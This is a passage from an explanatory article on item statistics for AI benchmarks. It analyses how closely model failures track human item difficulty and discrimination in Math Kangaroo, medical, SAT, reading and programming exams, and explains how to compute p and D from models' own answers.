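An observed correlation of -0.15 then gives a partial correlation of zero. An observed -0.30 gives -0.18, which p can't explain.

The partial correlation is more relevant to the original question about strong and weak learners. If p is the average of the two groups' success rates, the top group's rate is p + D/2 and the bottom group's is p - D/2. Among items with the same p, a higher D should therefore mean higher accuracy for a model that resembles the top group and lower accuracy for one that resembles the bottom group.

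The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between p and D. If an exam has many items on both sides of p = 0.5, D tends to rise and then fall as items get easier, and the formula will miss part of this relationship. A simple alternative is to compare items within narrow bands of p, such as 0.6 to 0.7.

Easier items do not always have a lower D. In the Cambridge reading data, difficulty and discrimination had a correlation of -0.374, so easier items tended to discriminate better. Part of this correlation comes from pooling tests of different levels, since the more advanced tests had harder items and lower average discrimination. An analyst therefore has to calculate the relationship between p and D for the specific exam, separately for each grade or level.

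### Interpreting high, zero and negative correlations

A high correlation means an item's difficulty for people helps predict whether a model will fail it. A benchmark builder can reasonably use p to choose items that are harder for that model, at least among similar items. But people and models may fail the same items for different reasons. A long problem may be hard for people because they get tired and hard for a model because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

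Re Depaolini and Hasson found a clear example of this outside exams. They trained several image networks to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures would look to people, and some reached about 80% of the noise ceiling. But one family of networks succeeded mainly by tracking image quality. The others often disagreed about which parts of a picture mattered, even when their predictions were about equally good.

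A correlation near zero is informative only if its confidence interval excludes the benchmark. Suppose the model's correlation with human item difficulty is 0.05, and the benchmark is a typical child's correlation of 0.35. With 14 items, the interval runs from about -0.49 to 0.57, so the model may follow human difficulty as closely as a typical child does, or not at all. With 120 items, it runs from about -0.13 to 0.23, so the analyst can conclude that the model's failures follow human difficulty less closely than a typical child's do. Unreadable pictures or wrong answer keys could still explain the low correlation.

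A clearly negative correlation with p means that the model does better on items that people find harder. The analyst should first check that a high value means "easy" in both columns and that the result isn't due to pooling. If the correlation remains, the most likely cause is a feature that gives the model trouble and is more common among the easy items. For example, if the easy items have pictures and the hard ones are text only, a model that reads pictures badly will have a negative correlation across the whole exam, though the correlation may still be positive within each type of item.

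## What two Math Kangaroo studies found

Two groups of researchers have compared models with children on Math Kangaroo problems. In the larger study, models tended to fail more often on the problems children found harder, but the correlation was weak. The smaller study had too few problems per exam to show whether such a relationship existed. Both groups concluded that models and children find different problems hard, and both suggested that models reason differently. Their published correlations support a more modest conclusion.

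### 840 problems and five measures

*Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* covers every problem from the US contests of 2020 to 2024, so its researchers couldn't bias the results by choosing problems. Nearly 30,000 children took part each year. Two grades share each exam, and the five years provide 120 problems for grades 1 and 2, 120 for grades 3 and 4, and 150 for each older pair. The study treats the two grades in a pair as separate groups, so each problem has two difficulty indices but only one set of model answers.

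The researchers calculated Pearson correlations between five measures and the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude-3. Newer models have long since overtaken all three. Children solved 64% of the problems on average, while GPT-4o solved 42% and Gemini-Pro 32%, so there were plenty of failures to analyze.

| Measure | Range over grades and models | GPT-4o average | Gemini-Pro average | Claude-3 average |
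|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty index | -0.09 to 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Discrimination index | -0.25 to 0.17 | -0.07 | -0.08 | -0.07 |
| Difficulty block | -0.10 to 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Entropy of children's choices | -0.26 to 0.10 | -0.14 | -0.12 | -0.13 |
| Time taken by children | -0.27 to 0.14 | -0.06 | -0.10 | -0.04 |

The study published the correlations for each grade but not these averages. Each average is the mean of the two grades' values for every exam, weighted by the number of problems. Its standard error is about 0.035, so averages above about 0.07 or below about -0.07 differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

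### Entropy and time taken

Entropy measures how widely children's answers are spread over the five options. If q is the share of children who choose an option, the formula adds up one term for each option:

entropy = -Σ q log₂ q

The entropy is 0 if every child chooses the same option and 2.32 if all five are equally popular. Suppose 40% of children solve each of two problems, so both have the same difficulty index. On the first, the other children divide evenly among the four wrong options, with 15% on each, and the entropy is 2.17. On the second, 54% choose the same wrong option and 2% choose each of the other three, and the entropy is 1.35. Many children probably guessed on the first problem, while the second seems to contain a trap.

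The researchers expected a positive correlation with entropy if the same problems confused models and children. They found mostly negative correlations and concluded that models are not much confused by problems on which children are undecided. But the negative correlations appear to show the opposite. The researchers coded a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, at least for the block correlations. With that coding, a negative correlation means that models solve fewer of the problems on which children's answers are widely spread.

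The difficulty correlations support this reading. An easy problem has a high difficulty index and low entropy, because most children choose the correct option, so the two measures should give correlations of opposite sign. In all 18 combinations of exam and model, the entropy correlation is within 0.05 of the difficulty correlation with its sign reversed. Entropy therefore adds almost no new information here. Checking whether models and children choose the same wrong options would be a better test of whether they fall for the same traps.

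To measure difficulty by time, the researchers added up how long children spent on each problem. They labeled the slower half of the problems hard and the faster half easy, then correlated these labels with the models' answers. This split treats a problem just above the median time the same as the slowest one on the exam. If the times follow a bell curve, the split alone weakens any correlation by about a fifth.

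Most of the correlations with children's solving time are slightly negative. The researchers took this to mean that models do better on problems that take children longer, and called it surprising. They don't report which label got the higher number. If it was "hard", a negative correlation means that models do worse on problems that take children longer, as most people would expect. This explanation is more likely because the correlations are most negative in grades 9 to 12, where models also do worse on problems that children find hard. It isn't certain, because a child with no idea how to start may skip a hard problem quickly.

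The researchers mention "surprising negative correlations" in their conclusions, but the entropy correlations are probably not surprising, and the time correlations may not be either. As the previous section explained, the negative correlations with discrimination are small enough for difficulty alone to produce them. That would require a correlation between p and D of about -0.5 for GPT-4o and Claude-3 and -0.8 for Gemini-Pro, but the study doesn't report the correlation between p and D.

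### A weak link with children's difficulty

According to the abstract of the 2024 study, there is no significant correlation between the models' abilities and young children's. But with 120 problems, any correlation beyond about 0.18 is significant, and with 150 the threshold is 0.16. Eleven of the 36 difficulty correlations are clearly above these thresholds, and three more are right at them. All 14 are positive, whereas chance alone would produce about two significant correlations, one of which would probably be negative.

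The 36 results are not independent because two grades share each set of model answers. The averages in the table avoid this problem, and all three for difficulty are significant. Their 95% intervals run from about 0.07 to 0.20 for GPT-4o and Claude-3, and from 0.04 to 0.17 for Gemini-Pro. In the body of the paper, the researchers describe a weak correlation that appears mostly in the higher grades. This summarizes the results better than the abstract does.

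The previous section's estimate of a typical child's correlation depends on the standard deviation of the difficulty index, which the study doesn't publish. If the standard deviation is 0.17, the estimate is about 0.35, and all three models would track how hard children find the problems much less closely than a child does. The estimate falls to 0.17 if the standard deviation is 0.08, and the models would then do about as well as a child. The larger standard deviation seems more likely, because the organizers mix easy and hard problems.

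Guessing probably explains some of the low correlations. Gemini-Pro solved only 25% to 28% of the problems on the three exams for grades 1 to 6, and blind guessing would solve 20%. After the usual correction for guessing, we can estimate that it solved fewer than one problem in ten without guessing. Most of its correct answers were therefore lucky, and luck doesn't depend on how hard a problem is for children. Its difficulty correlations for grades 3 to 6 were all between -0.06 and 0.01, about what we would expect from a model that mostly guesses, however it reasons. Its correlation for grade 2 was 0.27, the highest in the study, but it did no better on that exam, so this figure is probably partly due to luck too.

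### 114 problems and 68,000 Catalan students

*M3Kang*, a paper from Qualcomm AI Research at the ICLR 2026 conference, repeated the comparison with newer models. The Catalan mathematics society supplied the results of more than 68,000 students aged 10 to 18 from its 2024 contest, which had eight levels. The data cover 114 problems, about 14 per level. The researchers calculated Spearman correlations between the accuracy of seven models and four human statistics: the difficulty index, the discrimination index, the difficulty block and a new index based on the top 1% of students.

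The new index is the share of the top 1% of students who solve a problem. The reasoning is sensible, since a strong model might have more in common with the best students than with average ones. But 1% of 68,000 students is only about 85 per level. If 95% of them solve a problem, its rank depends on about four students' mistakes. The correlations with this index range from -0.58 to 0.82.

The table shows the correlations with the ordinary difficulty index. The averages are again calculated from the published values, this time weighting each level equally.

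| Model | Lowest of eight levels | Highest of eight levels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | -0.54 | 0.44 | -0.12 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | -0.44 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | -0.54 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | -0.57 | 0.23 | -0.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | -0.45 | 0.18 | -0.01 |
| Phi-4 | -0.41 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | -0.31 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The Qualcomm researchers couldn't reproduce the pattern from the 2024 study. They noticed that correlations tended to be negative at levels 2 and 3 and positive at levels 1 and 7, but found no explanation.

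These correlations may be due to chance. The 56 difficulty correlations average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 14 problems would also average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Across all four human statistics, 12 of the 224 correlations are clearly above the significance threshold of 0.54 and three are right at it, while chance alone would produce about 11.

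At Level 3, the four strongest models all have correlations between -0.44 and -0.57. This agreement is less convincing than it looks, because the models answered the same few problems and their results aren't independent evidence. Strong models also made few mistakes at this level, where Gemini-2.5-Pro scored higher than 99.7% of the students.

Claude-4-Sonnet's correlation of 0.92 at level 1 is the one result that stands out. If the level has 14 problems, this passes even the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 56 difficulty correlations, the minimum to pass is then 0.77. With eight problems or fewer, 0.92 wouldn't pass, and the paper doesn't report how many problems each level has. The value is also close to the highest possible, because three runs allow only four different accuracies and many problems must tie. If a model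 solves half of 14 problems every time and the rest are spread evenly over the other three accuracies, rho can't exceed 0.93. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model, had a correlation of -0.20 on the same problems. An analyst should look at the individual answers before drawing any conclusion from the 0.92.

The averages are more informative than the separate levels. Each average has a standard error of about 0.10 if the levels are equal in size. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, has an average of 0.05 with an interval from -0.15 to 0.24, which includes the 0.13 from the 2024 study. If its true average were 0.13, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. So for GPT-4o, at least, the failure to reproduce the earlier difficulty results is not evidence that they were wrong.

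All seven intervals also end below 0.35, the estimate for a typical child. This is some evidence that the models' success on a problem is less closely related to how hard students find it than a student's success would be, although Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5-3B solved only about 30% of the English problems and must often have guessed.

### Other differences between the studies

The two studies also calculated difficulty differently. The 2024 study divided correct answers by attempts. *M3Kang* defines its index as the average accuracy of all participants, which suggests that blanks counted as wrong. If so, a problem that many students skip would look harder in Catalonia than in the United States, even if the students were equally able. Catalan students also have more reason to skip problems, because only their contest deducts points for wrong answers.

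The two groups of children probably differed in ability relative to the difficulty of their contests. On the 2024 contest, GPT-4o ranked between the 17th and 46th percentiles of US children in grades 5 to 12. Among Catalan students of about the same ages, it ranked between the 37th and 94th. The scoring methods and sets of problems differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the students alone, but it is a good reason not to treat "children" as a single standard.

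The Qualcomm researchers also removed duplicates, keeping only the lowest-level copy of any problem that appeared at several levels. Organizers may reuse a hard problem for younger students as an easy problem for older ones. If so, this step removed easy problems from the older students' exams and narrowed their range of difficulty, which lowers the expected correlation.

The two studies code the difficulty blocks in opposite directions, which matters more than the choice of Spearman or Pearson. GPT-4o's block correlation averages -0.15 in the *M3Kang* results and 0.06 in the 2024 results. Reversing the sign of the *M3Kang* value puts both on the same scale, at 0.15 and 0.06. In both studies, GPT-4o did slightly better on the problems that the organizers considered easier.

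### Whether models reason differently from children

Both groups of researchers drew conclusions about reasoning from correlations. The 2024 study suggests that models rely on a kind of reasoning that differs from the knowledge children build up over the years. *M3Kang* offers a similar explanation for its results.

The best support for this view is that the correlations, averaged over exams, are probably lower than a child's in both studies. We would expect a closer match if models worked through the problems as children do, with the same steps and the same chances of a slip at each one. As a second argument, the 2024 researchers noted that GPT-4o scored 42% on the exams for grades 1 and 2 and 50% on those for grades 11 and 12, although children find the exams for the lower grades far easier.

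Neither argument distinguishes trouble with reasoning from trouble with reading the problem. Trouble with pictures can also produce a low correlation, and it would lower scores the most on the youngest children's exams, where 89% of the problems have pictures. On text-only problems, GPT-4o solved 92% in grades 1 and 2 and 66% in grades 11 and 12, so the older children's exam was harder for it too. Only 13 of the problems for grades 1 and 2 are text-only, but the difference is large. Guessing and refusals to answer could lower the correlations further.

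The 2024 data could settle much of this because they include 259 text-only problems, enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.13 from one of 0.35. If the models' correlations on those problems came close to a typical child's, trouble with pictures would explain most of the gap. If they stayed near 0.13, there would be a much stronger case that models reason differently from children. For now, different reasoning is one reasonable guess about why the correlation is weak, and the *M3Kang* results add little support for it.

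### Running the comparison on current models

Models now solve nearly all Math Kangaroo problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. MathArena's Kangaroo 2025 set has 168 problems in six grade groups, and each problem is a single image containing the text, the picture and the answer options.

| Model | Accuracy on Kangaroo 2025 |
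|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.3% |

Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 solved 96.67% of the problems at levels 7 and 8 and all of them at levels 11 and 12. Models have also improved on young children's problems. GPT-4o solved 39% of the problems for grades 3 and 4 in the 2024 study, while Doroshenko reports that GPT-5.5 scored 89.58% at levels 3 and 4, missing two to three of 24 problems. MathArena has retired the set because scores are so high and models may have seen the problems in training.

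The best models fail too few problems to give a reliable correlation. GPT-5.5 fails about nine of the 168 problems per run, and Claude Opus 4.8 fails none at levels 11 and 12, so its correlation there is undefined. By the earlier estimate, a model whose order of difficulty matches children's would have a correlation of only about 0.18 from one run at 95% accuracy. Even with all six exams combined, a researcher would get a significant result only about two times in three.

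Dekoninck and colleagues found that models still often go wrong on problems that require reasoning directly about a picture instead of first describing it in words. A correlation based on the few remaining failures would mostly show whether children find that kind of problem hard, which is a narrower question than the original one.

The comparison is still possible with a somewhat weaker model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which fails about 47 of the 168 problems. The model data is also available, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page lists item-level responses as released.

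The human data are harder to get. Math Kangaroo had 53,562 participants in the United States in 2025, but the tables on its statistics page cover total scores and participation, not individual problems. Even per-problem US figures wouldn't exactly match the MathArena set, because MathArena translated the Albanian version and each country adapts the problems. A researcher would need difficulty indices from the Albanian organizers, or would have to find the problems that the two countries share. Alternatively, a researcher could run newer models on the 840 older US problems, for which the 2024 researchers already have children's results. Those problems have been public for years, so a model may remember some of the answers, which would weaken the correlation in the same way as lucky guesses.

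## Comparisons with people in other exams and tasks

In the Math Kangaroo studies, models' success was at best weakly related to how hard children found the problems. Researchers have made similar comparisons on reading, medical, programming and other tests. Most found that models do somewhat better on the items people find easier, with correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5. The correlation was 0.87 on one programming exam, but that exam had only eight problems.

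### Six cognitive tasks and 1,547 children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that read text and images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The six multiple-choice tasks were mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind (working out what people in a story believe or feel), matrix reasoning (finding the missing picture in a pattern) and mental rotation (telling a rotated shape from its mirror image). Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in varying order.

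The testing software gave harder items to more able children, so the share of children who solved an item is a poor measure of its difficulty. The researchers therefore estimated difficulty with item response theory, which accounts for each child's ability.

Within each task, the correlations between model accuracy and how easy children found the items were small but mostly positive, and slightly higher for larger models. Mental rotation and mathematics add little to this result. All the models were close to chance on mental rotation, so their successes were mostly luck. In mathematics, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every item, which left their correlations undefined.

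Some of the mismatch comes from particular kinds of item. Children were relatively good at addition and poor at multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in pictures. Prompts mattered too, at least for small models. In a preliminary test, one small Qwen model scored between 27.9% and 57.0% in mathematics, depending on the prompt.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether models choose the same wrong options as children. They used a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of choices match exactly:

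divergence = Σ d × ln(d / m)

The comparison is between the share of children who chose each answer option and the share of the model's runs that did. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models' answers were closer to those of high-ability children, and the smallest models' answers were closer to those of low-ability children. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model.

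The result for larger models may mostly reflect accuracy. The researchers added 10⁻¹² to each share to avoid dividing by zero. If a model answers an item correctly in all ten runs, the divergence is 2.4 when 90% of children answer correctly and the rest choose the same wrong option, but 13.1 when only 50% answer correctly. A model that never makes a mistake therefore looks more like able children, although it has no errors to compare with theirs.

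### Predicted and experienced difficulty

Researchers can ask a model how hard an item is for people, or they can give it the item and see whether it fails. Li and colleagues did both in December 2025, with 21 models and four exams. To measure predicted difficulty, they gave each model the item with its correct answer and asked it to rate how hard students would find it. They calculated experienced difficulty from all 21 models' answers to the items. They correlated both measures with difficulty values or labels from real students.

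| Exam | Items | Predicted difficulty, average model | Experienced difficulty, all models | Items that 90% of models solve | Same, among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing (USMLE) | 667 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT Math | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

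The researchers concluded that experienced difficulty matches human difficulty even less well than predicted difficulty does. For the average model, the two match it almost equally well. The predictions of GPT-4.1, the best predictor, had an average correlation of 0.44 with human difficulty over the four exams, compared with 0.28 for experienced difficulty.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to prediction, because the experienced values combine 21 models, which averages out some luck, while each prediction comes from one model. When the researchers combined several models' predictions on SAT Math, the correlation rose from 0.56 for the best model to 0.66. This is a best case, because they added models in order of how well they agreed with the students.

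The last two columns help explain why the medical exam has the lowest correlation. The share of items that nearly all the models solved was 70.4% in the hardest third for people, only slightly below the 75.6% for the whole exam. On SAT Math, the share dropped from 54.6% for the whole exam to 32.2% for the hardest third, so the items that were hard for students were also harder for models. Few items were easy for people but hard for models. On every exam, the share of items that most models failed was at most 1.3% in the easiest third, partly because these models fail few items of any kind.

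A model's difficulty ratings are also almost unrelated to which items it fails. If we take one item that a model fails and one that it solves, the model rates the failed item as harder only 56% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. Its ratings must come mostly from something else, perhaps what it has read about exams and students.

More capable models aren't always better at predicting difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, well below GPT-4.1, although it did better on the medical exam. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 predicted difficulty levels most accurately on a large reading and writing test, while the newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate them.

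### A programming exam with eight problems

In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same final programming exam as 120 students. An automatic judge tested every program, and the models could revise a failed program a limited number of times. The rank correlation between the models' and students' pass rates was 0.866.

| Problems | Students' pass rates | Models' pass rate on each |
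|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.8%, 88.3%, 83.3%, 79.2%, 25.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 5.0%, 1.7% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 10% |

The models failed only 11 times in 80 attempts, and nine of those failures were on one problem. The correlation of 0.866 is the highest possible with these pass rates, because so many of them are tied. Of the 168 ways to assign the models' pass rates to the eight problems, two give a correlation this strong, one positive and one negative, and 2/168 is the researchers' p-value of 0.0119. The agreement is therefore probably real, but by the formula given earlier, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.98.

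Models and students can rank problems in exactly the same order of difficulty and still differ greatly in how often they solve them. All ten models solved one problem that three quarters of the students failed to solve, and nine solved another that only two students solved.

Yan and colleagues also studied larger sets of problems, for which they asked a single model to read a reference solution and predict each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. On 79 problems from 11 classes' exams, the predicted ratings had a correlation of -0.871 with students' pass rates. A negative correlation means agreement here, because higher ratings mean harder problems. On 106 problems from an introductory course, the correlation was -0.552. When the researchers compared that course's 16 exams as wholes, the correlation was close to zero, which they attribute to differences between the groups of students who took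 the exams.

### Models as pilot examinees

Test developers usually try out new items on people first. These pilots are slow and expensive, and they risk leaking the items. If the same items were hard for models and people, models could replace some of the people in these pilots.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 open-weight models with people. They used 549 reading, history and economics items from NAEP, the US survey of pupils' attainment, and 504 Cambridge reading items. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer option, averaged over four orders of the options, instead of running each model many times. They then correlated the probability of the correct option with the share of people who chose it.

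Pearson correlations were highest on reading items for intermediate learners of English (level B1), ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. They were weaker and less consistent elsewhere. On some history items for fourth graders, several models were more confident about the correct answer when the item was harder for children. Correlations may be higher on reading items because the passage contains the answer, while history items depend on memory. History and economics items also had more pictures, which the models received only as written descriptions.

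A pilot should also reveal which wrong options attract people. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a simple baseline that gives all wrong options the same probability. Only a few very large models beat it significantly, and only on the B1 items, even after the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to fit people's answers to the same items. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so adding more of them wouldn't make the group much more human. The researchers advise against using models for pilots without training them further.

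*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) compared several ways of using open-weight models to predict item difficulty on the USMLE and on PANCE, the US exam for physician assistants. The table shows the best model's rank correlation with human difficulty under each method, on 466 USMLE items and 370 PANCE items.

| What the model provides | USMLE | PANCE |
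|---|---|---|
| A right or wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Its probability for the correct option | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| A difficulty rating from 0 to 100 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Comparisons of items in pairs | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Probabilities work better than right-or-wrong answers for estimating difficulty because they contain more information. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% are both right, but the first was much closer to being wrong. Comparing pairs of items works better than rating single items, perhaps because a comparison requires only a judgment of which item is harder, not an estimate of the students' general level. Each item was compared at least 40 times, but 10 to 15 comparisons per item were enough for most models to reach about 95% of their final correlation.

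These values are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best model using the same items. On separate items, combining the methods with simple features such as item length gave correlations of up to 0.45 and 0.49. Direct ratings by Claude Opus 5 did about equally well. Predictions this accurate are useful for deciding which items to pilot first, but they are far from accurate enough to replace the pilot. The best open-weight model picked the harder of two items only 64% of the time.

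Models also vary too little to stand in for a whole population. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam.

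Song and Hong (2026) found the same lack of variety at the low end in a questionnaire study, *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* They had models answer 14 items about digital skills as 1,300 invented people, matched in background to real respondents. The 6,245 real adults chose the lowest category in 13.7% to 21.5% of answers, depending on the type of skill, while the models chose it in 0.2% to 0.3%. The models' answers were highly consistent across items, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have missed the problem.

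### Estimating human discrimination

A pilot should also show which items separate strong examinees from weak ones, and models are worse at predicting this than at predicting difficulty. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, 42 models each estimated the discrimination of the Cambridge reading items once without a role and three times as a low-, medium- or high-proficiency learner. Among items at the same level of English, the median correlation between the models' estimates and the real values was only 0.012.

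The researchers then had the models answer the items and calculated item-rest correlations, treating each of the 168 sets of answers as one examinee.

| Method | All items together | Within levels of English |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 168 direct predictions | 0.152 | 0.172 |
| Estimate from the models' answers | 0.255 | 0.231 |

The estimate from answers is higher in both columns. Within levels, the difference is uncertain because the 95% interval for the estimate from answers, 0.168 to 0.300, overlaps the interval for the direct prediction.

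The correlation comes from real differences between models. Within levels, it was 0.210 for the 42 models without roles, while the four versions of a single model gave an average of -0.006. Telling a model to act as a strong or weak learner hardly changed its answers, so it didn't create the differences in ability that discrimination depends on.

An exam builder could use estimated discrimination to choose items for review. Reviewing the 20% of items with the lowest estimates would find 40.8% of those whose real discrimination is 0.2 or less, about twice as many as reviewing the same number of items at random. But about three quarters of the reviewed items would have a real discrimination above 0.2.

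*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result in mathematics. It uses 1.7 million responses from 5,000 students on an online learning platform, mostly to problems for grades 6 to 8. Four models chose the harder problem in each of 10,000 pairs. In a separate test, they chose the problem that better separates strong students from weak ones. The models were right 63.7% to 68.6% of the time about difficulty, but only 31.1% to 46.9% of the time about discrimination, where guessing would give 50%.

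Scores this far below chance mean that the models' choices contain information, but in reverse. GPT-OSS-120B was right about discrimination 31.1% of the time, so reversing its choices could give the right answer up to 69% of the time. Part of the shortfall could come from unreadable answers, which the researchers counted as wrong. But that wouldn't explain why the model did worse when the two problems differed more in discrimination (23.9%) than when they were close (38.3%).

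Worden and colleagues suspect that models predict better discrimination for harder problems. The Cambridge results fit this explanation. For 19 of the 42 models, predicted discrimination tended to be higher where real discrimination was lower. These models' predictions were somewhat higher for harder items and longer passages, but in the real data harder items discriminated less well.

### Why the correlations differ so much

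The table shows the studies that compared human difficulty with models' own answers.

| Study | Subject | Items | Models behind each correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Programming | 8 | 10 | 0.87 |
| Säuberli and colleagues | English reading, B1 | At most 140 | 1 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Li and colleagues | SAT Math | 1,385 | 21 | 0.39 |
| Li and colleagues | English reading, all levels | 793 | 21 | 0.31 |
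| Xiong and colleagues | Medicine (USMLE) | 466 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Li and colleagues | Medicine (USMLE) | 667 | 21 | 0.13 |
| Tan and colleagues | Six children's tasks | Dozens to hundreds per task | 1 | Small, mostly positive |

The range of difficulty could explain much of the high correlation for programming. Students' pass rates on the eight problems ran from 0% to 95.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.40. By the earlier formula, even one typical student's results would have an expected correlation of about 0.8 with the pass rates, compared with 0.35 on an exam with a standard deviation of 0.17. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing. The children's tasks also have a wide range of difficulty, covering ages 5 to 12, but their correlations were small, possibly because so many of the items depend on pictures.

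Using more models reduces the effect of luck, but only if they fail enough items. On the USMLE, 21 models together gave a correlation of 0.13, while the right-or-wrong answers of one fairly small model gave 0.27. Most of the 21 could solve nearly every item. The small model had the highest correlation of 13 models, so part of its lead may be luck.

Pooling levels may have raised or lowered the correlation across all 793 reading items, as combining exams from different grades can. The B1 correlations come from a single level, so pooling doesn't affect them. They are also higher, which suggests that models and learners agree fairly well on those items.

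Subject alone doesn't explain the differences. Models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with students' results on SAT Math. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked models what percentage of students would answer NAEP mathematics problems correctly, and the correlations ranged from -0.139 to 0.137. Both exams test school mathematics, but they differ in their students, their problems and how the researchers recorded difficulty.

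The correlation between estimated difficulty and human difficulty depends on the estimation method at least as much as on the subject. On items from the same medical exam, it ranges from 0.13 using 21 models' right-or-wrong answers to 0.45 using a combination of pairwise comparisons, answer probabilities and item features. A gap that large between two subjects is therefore weak evidence that models resemble people more in one of them, unless the researchers used the same models and method for both.

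## Computing item statistics from models' own answers

Most AI benchmarks have no human answers to compare with, but their builders can still calculate p and D by using models as the rows of the response matrix, as in the invented table of ten models.

### The procedure, and what p and D then mean

1. Choose models from several developers and with a wide range of ability.
2. Give every model the same items, prompt and scoring, and save the full answers as well as the 0s and 1s.
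3. Calculate p for each item as the share of models that match the key. If the models have several runs each, average each model's runs first.
4. Rank the models by their scores on the other items, then calculate D from the top and bottom 27%, or the item-rest correlation from all of them.
5. Reread the items with a p below chance level, a negative D or the same result for every model.
6. Repeat the calculation without each developer's models in turn, and note which items change.
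7. Publish the list of models and the date along with the results.

The 200 examinees who take an exam can represent all the students in a school year, so p computed from their answers estimates p for that whole group. There is no comparable population of models, and researchers test the ones they can get and afford, so p describes only those models.

Changing the list can therefore change p a lot. Suppose we add to the invented table ten slightly modified copies of model A that all give the same answers as the original. The copies add no new information about either item, but they raise the seating item's p from 0.30 to 0.65 and lower the price item's p to 0.15. The top 27% now consists of five versions of model A, which raises the seating item's D from 0.67 to 1.

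D also means something different when it is computed from models' answers. Models with high totals tend to be larger and newer, and they are often better at following instructions and formatting answers as the scorer expects. Any of these differences can give an item a high D.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an analysis of a task in bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests, that asks which animal a character is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models solved them, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name, so two items could have closely matching results because they shared an answer, not because they both measured deduction.

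### Older models on MMLU, newer models on MMLU-Pro

The same researchers built OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. They used it to analyze 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, using answers from 66 models that predate November 2023. They also analyzed 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, using answers from 72 models from after June 2024. Its designers meant MMLU-Pro to be harder and cleaner than MMLU, with more wrong options per item and expert review.

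| Difficulty index | MMLU items | Average item-rest correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Average item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | -0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which all 72 models had the same result, because their item-rest correlation is undefined.

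Each of 654 MMLU-Pro items was solved by at least 60% of the newer models, while only 76 MMLU items were solved by at least 60% of the older models. The two sets contain different items, so these figures can't measure how much models improved. But MMLU-Pro, the supposedly harder benchmark, was much easier for the newer models than MMLU was for the older ones.

A quarter of the MMLU items have a p below 0.2, although blind guessing among four options would give 0.25. With only 66 models, some items on which every model guesses will fall below 0.2 by chance. But the items below 0.2 are still worth checking for traps and wrong answer keys, especially since strong models did no better on them than weak ones.

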